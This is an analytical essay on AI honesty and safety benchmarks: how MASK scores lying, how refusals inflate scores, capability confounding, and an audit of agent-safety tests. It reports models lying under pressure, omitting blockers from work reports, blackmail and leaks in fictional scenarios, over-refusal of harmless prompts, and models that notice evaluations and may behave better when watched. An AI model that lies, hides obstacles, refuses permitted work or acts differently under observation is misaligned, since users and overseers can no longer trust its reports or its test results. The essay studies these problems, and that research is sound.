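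The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with confidence $p$ and is right exactly that often. Its calibration error is zero, but its Brier score is $p(1-p)$, where lower is better. A model with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy scores 0.24, while one with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the second scores better only because it answers more questions correctly.

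### How MASK separates lying from being wrong

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues built MASK to measure honesty separately from knowledge. Each of its 1,500 test cases starts with a proposition, which is a factual claim with one part left open, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers know the true value, in this case 11.4%.

The model is first asked about the proposition three times in neutral terms to find out what it believes. For yes-or-no propositions, it is also asked two related questions whose answers should fit with the first. If the answers are inconsistent, the model is recorded as having no belief on the matter.

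Separately, the model receives a human-written pressure prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. For the poverty claim, the prompt might ask for a campaign speech boasting that hardly anyone is poor. Most of the prompts do not openly ask the model to contradict what it believes. Some ask it to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, to invent statistics or to defend an earlier false statement.

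Another language model then reads each answer and records which value of the proposition it asserts, if any. A program compares what the tested model said under pressure with its belief. A match counts as honest and a mismatch as a lie, while a case where the model avoided taking a position or had no stable belief counts as neither. The program measures accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the truth. If the true poverty rate was 11%, a model that believes it was 3% and says so under pressure is inaccurate but honest, while a model that believes it was 11% but writes 3% is accurate but lying.

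Some cases have no belief questions because the instructions supply the fact. For example, a company might disclose a product fault in the instructions and encourage the model to reassure customers. Such cases make up 27% of the 500 private cases used for Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard.

Two checks suggest that the labels are mostly right. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated label in 86.4% of them. They also followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to remove the pressure to lie. When they excluded evasive answers, the model's own account of whether it had lied matched the automated label 83.6% of the time. Neither check shows why a model said something false. MASK builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios instead of testing for it, so some of the lies may be closer to playing an assigned role.

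Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but to lie more often. Training compute had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that scaling alone does not make models honest. That conclusion is sound, but the −0.60 also depends on what their honesty score counts.

### How evasive answers raise the score

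MASK's main score is one minus the share of cases in which the model lies. An evasive answer, a refusal and the lack of a stable belief therefore all count as much as an honest answer. Let $e$ be the share of cases in which the model evades or has no belief, and let $\ell$ be the share of the remaining cases in which it lies. Then

$$\text{MASK score} = 1 - (1-e)\,\ell, \qquad \text{explicitly honest share} = (1-e)(1-\ell)$$

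Raising $e$ always improves the first number if the model ever lies, and always reduces the second if it is ever honest.

A model can raise its MASK score by refusing more often, and one that refused every request would score 100. Suppose a model lies in 45 of 100 cases, is honest in 30 and evades in 25, for a score of 55. After its developer trains it to refuse more often, it declines a third of the requests it used to answer, whether or not it would have lied. It now lies in 30 cases, is honest in 20 and evades in 50. Its score rises to 70, although it gives fewer honest answers and is still honest 40% of the time when it takes a position.

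Something similar happened between two versions of Llama 3.1. The table shows the published rates for both versions and three other models. An answer counts as committed if the model took a position and had a belief that the position could be compared with.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | MASK score | Honest share of committed answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9 | 51% | 23.0% |
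| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.1% | 43.5% | 29.4% | 56.5 | 38% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0 | 44% | 72.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4 | 64% | 82.2% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0 | 18% | 72.5% |

The larger Llama 3.1 scores 15.5 points higher on MASK than the smaller one but gives fewer explicitly honest answers. If it had only committed to an answer less often, and lied at the smaller model's rate when it did, its score would still have been about 13 points higher. Most of the apparent gain in honesty therefore comes from evasion or missing beliefs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has almost the same score as the larger Llama but is explicitly honest more than twice as often.

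Llama 3.2 1B has the best score of the 32 models in the full results. This tiny model rarely has a stable belief, so it has few opportunities to lie. When it does commit to an answer, it is honest about half the time, as one would expect from a model answering yes-or-no questions more or less at random.

The same scoring rule also ties honesty to harmlessness. About an eighth of the private cases ask for disinformation, and refusing such a request counts as harmless on a safety benchmark and as not lying on MASK. If a developer makes a model refuse more readily, both scores can rise even though the model is no more willing to state its beliefs. Across many models, differences in how readily they refuse would then make honesty and harmlessness correlate. These differences might also make honesty appear to conflict with helpfulness, because models that refuse more readily also refuse more harmless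 requests.

The explicitly honest share avoids this problem, but it treats declining to comment as no better than lying, which is unfair to a model with good reason not to answer. It also penalises small models for lacking beliefs. Publishing all three shares, as in the full MASK results, lets readers choose the measure that suits their question.

### Which models produce the negative relation

The published rates for the 32 models also show how much the relation between honesty and capability depends on the scoring. The next table gives rank correlations, using accuracy on MASK's belief questions as a rough measure of capability.

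| Way of scoring honesty | All 32 models | The 21 models with accuracy above 60% |
|---|---|---|
| MASK score | −0.55 | +0.21 |
| Explicitly honest share | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Honest share of committed answers | −0.49 | +0.25 |

Across all 32 models, the MASK score falls as accuracy rises, but the share of explicitly honest answers hardly changes. More accurate models take a position more often, which adds both lies and honest answers. They also lie in a larger share of the cases where they take a position, so less frequent evasion does not fully explain why their scores are lower.

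The second column changes the results more. Among the 21 more accurate models, all three correlations are positive, although with so few models none is clearly different from zero. The negative relation comes mainly from the contrast between these models and 11 weaker ones, which lie less often. Some of the weaker models probably fail to detect what the pressure prompt is meant to elicit, which makes their answers look honest.

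Accuracy is an awkward measure here because a model with no belief is marked wrong for accuracy but is not counted as lying. This lowers the correlation between accuracy and the MASK honesty score whenever the two are compared. Training compute does not have this flaw, although missing beliefs still raise small models' honesty scores. When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues removed cases in which a model had no belief, the negative correlation between compute and honesty weakened but did not disappear.

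They also tried a stricter test, running each pressure prompt ten times and counting the model as lying if it lied at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%, and Llama 3.2 1B's rose from 13.1% to 35.8%. The correlation with compute was weaker on this measure, and it disappeared when they removed the cases without a belief. Larger models that stay honest once are apparently more likely than smaller ones to stay honest every time.

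### Do more capable models still lie more?

Newer models do not fit the 2025 pattern well. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3 on the leaderboard and Claude Opus 4 scores 87.9. Both have far more knowledge than the tiny models that did best in the original results. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scores only 55.9 and Llama 4 Maverick 49.7, so the capabilities these newer models share have not been enough to make a model honest.

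Evasion probably doesn't account for the highest scores. Scale Labs puts the share of evasive answers and missing beliefs at about 25–35% across models. If Claude Sonnet 4 falls within that range, it gives explicitly honest answers in at least 60% of cases, compared with 47.6% for the best model in the original paper. But not every model falls within that range, since Llama 3.1 405B was at 50.4% in the original results.

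Among models tested on both MASK and other benchmarks, honesty now rises with capability. MASK honesty has a correlation of +0.52 with ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and +0.47 with LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of tasks. The correlation with Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, is only +0.15 (95% interval −0.21 to +0.50). Each correlation is based on 24 to 28 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro lies unusually often for its capability, and excluding it raises all three correlations.

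The results are less encouraging when models are compared by training compute. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication, adds seven recent models to the original data. Accuracy still rises with compute. Most of the new models also fit the original trend of honesty falling as compute rises, and several are on or below the trend line. However, two are much more honest than the trend predicts and are also among the most accurate. The compute figures for the new closed models are estimates.

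These results disagree partly because training compute and benchmark scores are different measures of capability, and partly because the studies tested different models. A list of recent, mostly capable models leaves out the tiny ones that appeared honest because they lacked beliefs.

The way the test prompts were developed may also favour newer models. The prompt writers tried out pressure prompts on seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and looked for prompts that worked. A prompt that works on one model may fail on another for reasons unrelated to honesty. This puts the seven models at a disadvantage, and because they are older than most of the current leaders, it can create a positive correlation between capability and honesty. It may also explain part of the gap between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter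 versions of Llama 3.1, since the larger one was not among the seven.

The negative relation from 2025 therefore does not hold for capable models in general. The evidence for a positive relation is also thin, and a few developers' training choices could produce one. Claude Sonnet 4 scores higher than the larger Claude Opus 4 from the same generation, and the older Claude 3 Opus (79.0) scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning (72.3).

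Other evidence suggests that models' honesty depends on what developers train them to value. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes and estimated how much each model preferred honest actions, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty tended to lie less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.52 when cases where the model had no belief are counted as not lying. The same training could produce both the preferences and the behaviour under pressure, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

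Honesty can also change while the model's weights stay the same. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) recorded models' internal activity on prompts for honest and dishonest behaviour. They found the direction in which the two kinds of activity differed most and added it while the models were answering, most strongly in the middle layers. Llama 3.1 8B's honesty score rose from 20.8% to 38.0%, and Mistral 7B's from 18.9% to 32.9%.

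The starting scores in that experiment are close to the shares of explicitly honest answers that Ren, Agarwal and colleagues published for the same models. The measure therefore seems to count only honest answers, and if so, the models could not have improved their scores by evading more. The experiment shows that a model's knowledge does not determine how honest it is. But Góral and colleagues report results only for MASK, so the steered models may have become less helpful or less capable.

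### Honesty and helpfulness in the same answer

People often say something slightly false because it is more useful. For example, they usually round to the nearest five minutes when a stranger asks for the time. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) used a game from psychology to study how models handle such choices.

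In the game, a model guides a tourist who must pick one of three mushrooms. A mushroom's tastiness is the sum of a value for its colour (+2, 0 or −2) and one for its pattern (+1, 0 or −1). Only the model knows these values, and it can mention only one feature. Saying "spots are +1" is honest if it is true, and helpful if it leads the tourist to a tastier mushroom. Saying "spots are +2" may be more persuasive, but it is false. A true statement about a neutral colour may not help the tourist.

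Liu and colleagues describe the guide's choice with a weighted sum:

$$U = \lambda\, U_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\lambda)\, U_{\text{honest}}$$

$U_{\text{helpful}}$ is the tastiness that the tourist can expect after hearing the statement. $U_{\text{honest}}$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. At $\lambda = 0$ the guide cares only about honesty, and at $\lambda = 1$ only about helpfulness. If the best false statement improves the tourist's expected mushroom by $g$ points over the best true one, a guide who always picks the higher total will lie when

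$$g > \frac{2(1-\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

The researchers estimated $\lambda$, the weight a model gives to helpfulness, from the answers of seven models, allowing for some randomness in their choices. In the first experiment the models could choose among 30 statements, so they could often find one that was both true and helpful. Two of the models were tested before and after preference training, which uses people's ratings to guide a model's behaviour. Both became more truthful and more helpful after training, although the estimated $\lambda$ rose from 0.56 to 0.68 for Llama 2 and fell from 0.55 to 0.50 for Mixtral. Before training, both models were evidently well short of the best combinations of truthfulness and helpfulness available to them, so they could improve on both.

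Asking models to reason step by step before answering, by contrast, made the smaller models more helpful but often less honest. For the preference-trained version of Mixtral, $\lambda$ rose from 0.50 to 0.85. By the inequality above, this reduced the improvement in the tourist's mushroom needed to make a lie worthwhile from 2 points to about 0.35. The models' written reasoning focused on helping the tourist, which may have led them to give truth less weight. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful and generally helpful, with little change in $\lambda$, so the game did not require models to lie in order to be helpful.

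The second experiment forced the model to choose between honesty and helpfulness. The model saw a single statement, either false but helpful or true but misleading, and could only say it or keep silent. Before preference training, both Llama 2 and Mixtral favoured helpfulness. Preference training made both more balanced, and Mixtral came to prefer honesty. GPT-4 Turbo refused to make false statements, however helpful, unless instructed to focus on helpfulness. The preference-trained Mixtral became less truthful when instructed to be honest, so a change in a weak model's answers does not always reflect a change in its priorities.

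These models are now several generations old, and the effect of reasoning varies among newer ones. On the MASK leaderboard, extended reasoning raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72.3 to 82.1. For OpenAI's o3-mini, going from low to high reasoning effort lowers the score from 49.7 to 46.8, a difference within the margins of error. MASK also differs from the mushroom game, where the lie helps the person who hears it. In many MASK cases, the lie serves whoever wrote the instructions and misleads someone else.

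### When someone wants a falsehood

The two mushroom experiments correspond to two kinds of real-world request. In one kind, a better answer removes the conflict between honesty and helpfulness. For example, an assistant can give truthful, tactful feedback on a weak business plan and suggest improvements, or write an advertisement that emphasizes a product's real strengths. A weak model may flatter or exaggerate because it cannot find anything both true and useful, so greater capability should make it both more honest and more helpful.

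In the other kind, the person wants the falsehood itself. A model cannot honestly give a propagandist a convincing fake statistic, however capable it is. A more capable model might refuse more reliably or write a better lie, depending on its training. A benchmark that contains mostly such requests can therefore show honesty falling as capability rises, even if models are becoming more honest everywhere else.

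A request for a falsehood does not always set honesty against helpfulness. Refusing to write disinformation makes an assistant no less helpful than refusing to help build a bomb. If a company legitimately wants its assistant to keep something confidential, the assistant can decline to discuss it rather than lie. The conflict remains when only a false statement will meet a legitimate user's need, as when the user wants a polite but false excuse for missing a dinner. Even then, it is debatable whether the model is being dishonest by drafting the excuse, since the user will tell the lie. MASK, however, counts false claims as the model's lies even in text meant for other audiences, such as press statements.

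Omissions are a harder case because MASK measures only false statements and counts an omission as evasion, even when it misleads the user. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In two other tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section titled "Blocker Deception". The word "deception" fits because such an omission lets a user believe the work is complete, but a score like MASK's would not count it as a lie.

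Harmlessness improved and one aspect of honesty got worse between these two models, which is consistent with a tradeoff. But the models differ in capability and in much of their training, and the improvement and the decline appeared in different tests. The two changes may be linked, because a model that stops using improper means to get around obstacles has more unfinished work to report. Even if that is part of the explanation, the conflict is not fixed. OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. If those instructions don't also increase improper actions, the model can report its obstacles more honestly without becoming less harmless.

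## Capability as a common cause of the scores

General capability can hide a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness by raising both scores. It can also make a tradeoff appear where none exists, if it raises one score and lowers the other. Researchers can correct for this with a partial correlation, but the correction depends on how accurately the capability score measures capability. It can also fail when errors in the other scores depend on capability.

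### Adjusting for capability

To compute a partial correlation, a researcher first fits a line that predicts helpfulness from capability and records how far each model lies above or below it. A positive difference, or residual, means that the model is more helpful than its capability would lead one to expect. The researcher does the same for harmlessness and then correlates the two sets of residuals. One formula gives the same result directly from the three ordinary correlations:

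$$r_{hs\cdot c} = \frac{r_{hs} - r_{hc}\,r_{sc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{hc}^2)(1-r_{sc}^2)}}$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness, $s$ is harmlessness and $c$ is capability. The product $r_{hc}\,r_{sc}$ is the correlation that $h$ and $s$ would have if capability were the only thing connecting them. The denominator rescales the result, because residuals vary less than the original scores.

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at +0.20 across a set of models, and correlate with capability at 0.80 and 0.60. Capability by itself would produce a correlation of 0.48, so +0.20 is surprisingly low:

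$$r_{hs\cdot c} = \frac{0.20 - 0.80 \times 0.60}{\sqrt{(1-0.64)(1-0.36)}} = \frac{-0.28}{0.48} = -0.58$$

Among equally capable models, the more helpful ones are clearly less harmless. Capability hid this tradeoff by raising both scores.

In another set of models, helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at −0.30, which looks like a tradeoff. But helpfulness correlates with capability at 0.70 and harmlessness at −0.50, perhaps because stronger models carry out harmful requests more competently. Capability by itself would then produce a correlation of −0.35:

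$$r_{hs\cdot c} = \frac{-0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{(1-0.49)(1-0.25)}} = \frac{0.05}{0.62} = +0.08$$

Confounding by general capability produced the apparent tradeoff. Readers who saw only the two raw correlations would have looked for the tradeoff in the wrong set of models.

The formula assumes that the scores vary linearly with capability, and that capability influences the aims rather than the reverse. The second assumption is doubtful for finished models, because safety training may have changed their final capability. A partial correlation also has no units, so a developer cannot use −0.58 to work out how many points of harmlessness a model loses for a given gain in helpfulness.

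### What a poor capability score does

A capability score contains some noise. Its reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences in capability. If the reliability is 0.7, every correlation with the score is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 0.84. In the first example, the correlations with capability would be 0.67 and 0.50 instead of 0.80 and 0.60. The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness stays at +0.20 because it does not involve the capability score. The formula then gives a partial correlation of −0.21 instead of −0.58, so most of the tradeoff disappears again.

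Measuring capability poorly can also produce a partial correlation when the true one is zero. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at 0.48 and capability fully explains the relation, so the true partial correlation is zero. If the capability measure has a reliability of 0.7, the estimated partial correlation is +0.22, and a researcher might conclude that the two aims support each other.

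Adding models does not fix this. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses simulations and examples from social science to show that false findings of this kind are most common when samples are large and reliability is moderate. In some cases the error rate approached 100%. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, so the researcher becomes more confident in a spurious result.

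A reliability of 0.7 is realistic for a single benchmark. Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.675 on average. If a common ability is all they share, 0.675 is also the reliability of one benchmark, and the average of $k$ benchmarks has a reliability of $0.675k/(1+0.675(k-1))$. The table below applies these values to both examples.

| Capability score | Reliability | True value −0.58 | True value 0 |
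|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | −0.58 | 0.00 |
| Twelve benchmarks | 0.96 | −0.52 | +0.04 |
| Two benchmarks | 0.81 | −0.32 | +0.16 |
| About one benchmark | 0.70 | −0.21 | +0.22 |

A capability measure built from twelve benchmarks recovers nearly all of the tradeoff, but one built from two misses almost half of it. A researcher who knows the measure's reliability can correct for this by dividing each correlation with capability by the square root of the reliability before using the formula. But the reliability is hard to know, because a benchmark can give very consistent results when researchers split its questions in half and still miss much of what makes a model capable. For example, an exam in academic subjects may rank models precisely without showing how well they use tools.

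### How closely helpfulness tracks capability

The first example assumed a correlation of 0.80 between helpfulness and capability, close to what *Safetywashing* reported in 2024. Ren and colleagues compared their chat models' capability scores with two measures of what people prefer. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, where another language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Training compute had almost the same correlations with the two measures, 0.80 and 0.62.

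Ren and colleagues compared these correlations with the 0.675 between capability benchmarks and the 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. By those standards, MT-Bench looks much like another capability test. Some of the best base models also scored higher on it than many chat models, although developers train only the chat models to be assistants. Ren and colleagues therefore warned of "safetywashing", or presenting capability gains as safety gains, and recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

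That recommendation is sensible, but helpfulness is still real despite the correlation, because an assistant that knows more and reasons better helps people more. Adjusting for capability does leave little to study, though. With a correlation of 0.79, capability leaves 38% of the variance in MT-Bench rankings unexplained, and part of that is noise. Any tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness at equal capability has to appear in that remainder.

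The choice of harmlessness benchmark matters just as much. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, correlated with capability at +0.82. MACHIAVELLI has models play text adventure games and counts their ethical violations, among other things. That count correlated with capability at −0.53 when scored so that higher is safer. If capability were the only link between the aims, MT-Bench would correlate at about +0.65 with ETHICS and −0.42 with MACHIAVELLI. Two researchers testing the same models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, even if the two aims were unrelated at equal capability.

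Correlations can also make small differences look large. MACHIAVELLI scores changed little from model to model, so even a strong negative correlation might reflect a negligible loss of safety. In a discussion of the paper, the commenter nostalgebraist argued that researchers should report both a benchmark's correlation with capability and how much its scores vary across models.

### Are newer models safer because they are more capable?

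In the same discussion, the commenter shash42 raised a more basic objection to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post in which adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised their findings. Newer models are more capable, shash42 pointed out, and have probably also had more safety training. A benchmark could then correlate with capability because of when developers built the models, even if capability does nothing to improve the score. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their newest models, for example, more capable models would start to score as safer on tests of that knowledge. A researcher could also deliberately weaken a correlation by choosing more models with extra safety training.

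The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal link and that they depend on both the benchmarks and the set of models. He defended them as a starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist as models improve. He thought they make most sense among models built with the same mix of training techniques, or even within one model family, an idea that an earlier draft of the paper had emphasized more. Base and chat models had different correlations on several tests, but the differences were smaller and less consistent than he and his colleagues had expected.

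The objection is serious for anyone asking whether capability makes models safer, but it matters less when controlling for capability. Suppose newer models are more harmless only because of extra safety training, and more helpful only because they are more capable. Helpfulness and harmlessness will then correlate across models of different ages, but comparing equally capable models removes that correlation, even though capability never affected harmlessness.

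Adjustment fails if newer models also improve in ways that the capability score misses. For instance, developers may have become better at teaching models to follow instructions, which raises helpfulness without changing exam results. Some of the correlation due to model age would then remain after adjustment and make the aims look more compatible than they are. adamk's suggestion of staying within one class of models deals with this better than a more elaborate capability score would, but it leaves fewer models to compare.

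### An audit with real scores

The July 2026 audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* adjusts actual safety scores for general capability. It covers up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, and uses four benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools). In R-Judge, a model labels 571 records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of each of 44 harmful tasks an agent completes. Only five models had AgentDojo results, which is too few for any conclusion.

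The researchers measured capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, which they ran on every model under the same conditions. To adjust for capability, they ranked the models on it, on a safety score and on an outcome such as task success. They then predicted the safety and outcome rankings from the capability ranking and computed a rank correlation between the residuals. Using ranks keeps one extreme model from dominating the result and allows for relationships that consistently rise or fall without following a straight line. For the 18 models with scores on all three of the larger benchmarks, the audit's main adjusted result was +0.75 with this method and +0.74 with the ordinary partial correlation formula applied to ranks.

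The audit's apparent tradeoff was between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognises as harmless. The correlation between them went from −0.64 to +0.02 when the researchers expanded the sample from seven models to 18, so the tradeoff disappeared before anyone controlled for capability. Adjusting the +0.02 for the GPQA scores that the audit also lists gives about −0.05, so capability was not hiding a tradeoff among the 18 models.

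Seven models were too few to estimate the correlation reliably. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the estimate from all 18 is unstable, since leaving out one developer's models can move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

Correlations with capability were unstable too. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20. Specificity correlated at about 0.48 with the GPQA scores that developers published for the 18 models, but at only 0.07 with the audit's own GPQA runs, which covered those models and two more. The two extra models or the different test conditions may have caused the drop, but either way, a researcher who relied on published scores would have made a much larger adjustment for capability.

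The scoring rule also had a large effect. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe, correlated at only 0.16, although both were calculated from the same answers. F1 also rewards warning indiscriminately. A model that labels every record unsafe scores 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

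### Safety and task success at equal capability

The audit's adjusted results are more relevant to whether harmlessness reduces helpfulness. The researchers compared the safety scores with three outcomes from other tests. The first was success on 40 multi-step retail tasks from τ²-bench, which tests agents that talk with simulated users. The second was whether models avoided blackmail and leaking information in fictional scenarios. The third was how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

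| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

More capable models did better on the retail tasks, but none of the three safety scores had a detectable relation to task success after adjustment. This is weak evidence against a tradeoff, because the 95% intervals are very wide. They run from −0.62 to +0.41 for R-Judge, from −0.28 to +0.62 for InjecAgent and from −0.79 to +0.23 for AgentHarm. The AgentHarm interval includes the −0.58 of the first worked example. With 18 models, a true correlation would have to be about 0.62 for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

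A smaller check used the harmless prompts from XSTest. After adjustment for capability, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and answering those prompts was only +0.01, so models that did less harm on AgentHarm were no more likely to refuse harmless requests. But with only 17 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.5. There was also little over-refusal to explain, since most of the models refused 15% of the harmless prompts or fewer. The exceptions were Claude 3 Haiku, at 60%, and o3-mini, at 30%.

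The one strong adjusted correlation, +0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, has an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure harmful compliance, so the result shows that two tests of the same aim agree at equal capability. It also shows that the adjustment left more than noise, but it is not evidence about how different aims relate.

Capability may confound the comparison in the top row of the table. Among the 20 models with both results, capability correlated at +0.60 with task success and −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. Capability alone would produce a correlation of about −0.25 between doing useful work and behaving well in the scenarios, which a researcher could mistake for a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. But the relation between capability and bad behaviour may not last. When the researchers extended the scenarios to 40 models, including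 newer ones, the correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either no change or a large one.

### When failure looks like harmlessness

AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Its score depends on how much of the task an agent completes, and refusals do not enter into it separately. If an agent attempts a share $a$ of the harmful tasks and completes a share $q$ of the steps when it tries, its safety score is

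$$1 - aq$$

Two agents that each attempt 60% of harmful tasks are equally willing to do harm. If one completes 90% of the steps in the tasks it attempts and the other completes 30%, their safety scores are 0.46 and 0.82. The less capable agent will presumably fail at useful tasks as well, so the scores suggest a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness even though the agents differ only in competence.

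Llama 3.1 8B may be an example. It had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, 0.89, and the second-lowest published GPQA score. It recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, and it gave valid output in only 116 of 300 InjecAgent tests. This pattern fits a model that struggles with agent tasks at least as well as a careful one. When the researchers had another model count refusals in the AgentHarm transcripts, the refusal rate correlated at 0.69 with the safety score across 19 models, so refusals explain much of the score but not all of it.

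A failed attack harms nobody, so for some purposes it is reasonable to count failure as safe. But the question here is whether making a model more harmless makes it less helpful, and a developer would not choose incompetence as a safety measure. Adjusting for capability should remove the effect of competence, but MMLU and GPQA measure academic knowledge, and an agent that knows a lot of chemistry may still be bad at using tools. Remaining differences in tool-use skill could explain some of AgentHarm's adjusted correlation of −0.23 with task success.

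The effect does not dominate across the whole set of models. AgentHarm safety has a correlation of about +0.12 with the published GPQA scores, whereas incompetence alone would make that correlation negative. Stronger models may refuse more often, which would offset their greater ability to complete the tasks they attempt. The correlation can be near zero even if both effects are large.

InjecAgent has a similar problem because its scores depend on how invalid outputs are counted. The share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% and correlated with capability at 0.55, so the counting rule affects weak models most. Llama 3.1 8B resisted 32% of attacks if only valid outputs count, 12% if invalid outputs count as successful attacks, and 74% if they count as safe. o3-mini produced only valid outputs, so it scored 87% under every rule. Across all models, the adjusted correlation with task success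 was +0.16, +0.30 and +0.09 under these three rules. The choice of rule did not change any of the audit's conclusions about InjecAgent, but it could easily change which of two models scores higher.

### Models that recognise tests

Strong models can also appear more harmless than they are because they may notice they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score overstates its harmlessness in ordinary use.

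Suppose a model refuses a share $h$ of harmful requests in ordinary use but refuses all of them when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in a share $a$ of cases, its score is

$$a + (1-a)h$$

A weak model that recognises 10% of tests and ordinarily refuses 90% of harmful requests scores 0.91. A strong model that recognises 96% of tests and ordinarily refuses only half of harmful requests scores 0.98, even though it is less harmless. If two strong models both recognise 96% of tests, a 40-point gap in their ordinary refusal rates shrinks to less than two points on the test.

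The real distortion is probably much smaller, because a model can consider that it is in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports results from Anthropic's own audits, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. They connected awareness of a test to a choice or action in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. If 43% applied to the strong model in the example, it would score 0.72, still well above its true 0.50. But the audits covered many kinds of behaviour, and a choice shaped by awareness need not be a safer one. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

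An error that grows with capability need not distort an adjusted correlation much if researchers measure capability well. Suppose helpfulness correlates with capability at 0.80, while true harmlessness is unrelated to capability and correlates with helpfulness at −0.30. At equal capability, the correlation between helpfulness and true harmlessness is −0.50. Now suppose models recognise tests, which adds half a standard deviation to the harmlessness score for every standard deviation of capability. The raw correlation changes from −0.30 to +0.09, which hides the tradeoff. Controlling for a perfect capability score restores the correlation of −0.50, because the score predicts the added error exactly. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.7, the adjusted correlation is only −0.23, compared with −0.40 if models never recognised tests.

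Adjustment also works less well if the error does not change linearly with capability. Weak models may look harmless because they fail at harmful tasks, and strong models because they recognise the test, so models in the middle of the range would look the most harmful. A straight line fitted to such scores can be nearly flat, and subtracting it would then correct almost nothing. Using ranks instead of raw scores does not help, because harmlessness would still fall and then rise as capability increases.

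It is also uncertain how closely test recognition follows capability. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that it grows with model size according to a power law in four model families. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) notes that this finding typically rested on only one or two sizes per family. That is enough to show a trend across families, but too few to establish the shape of the curve within one.

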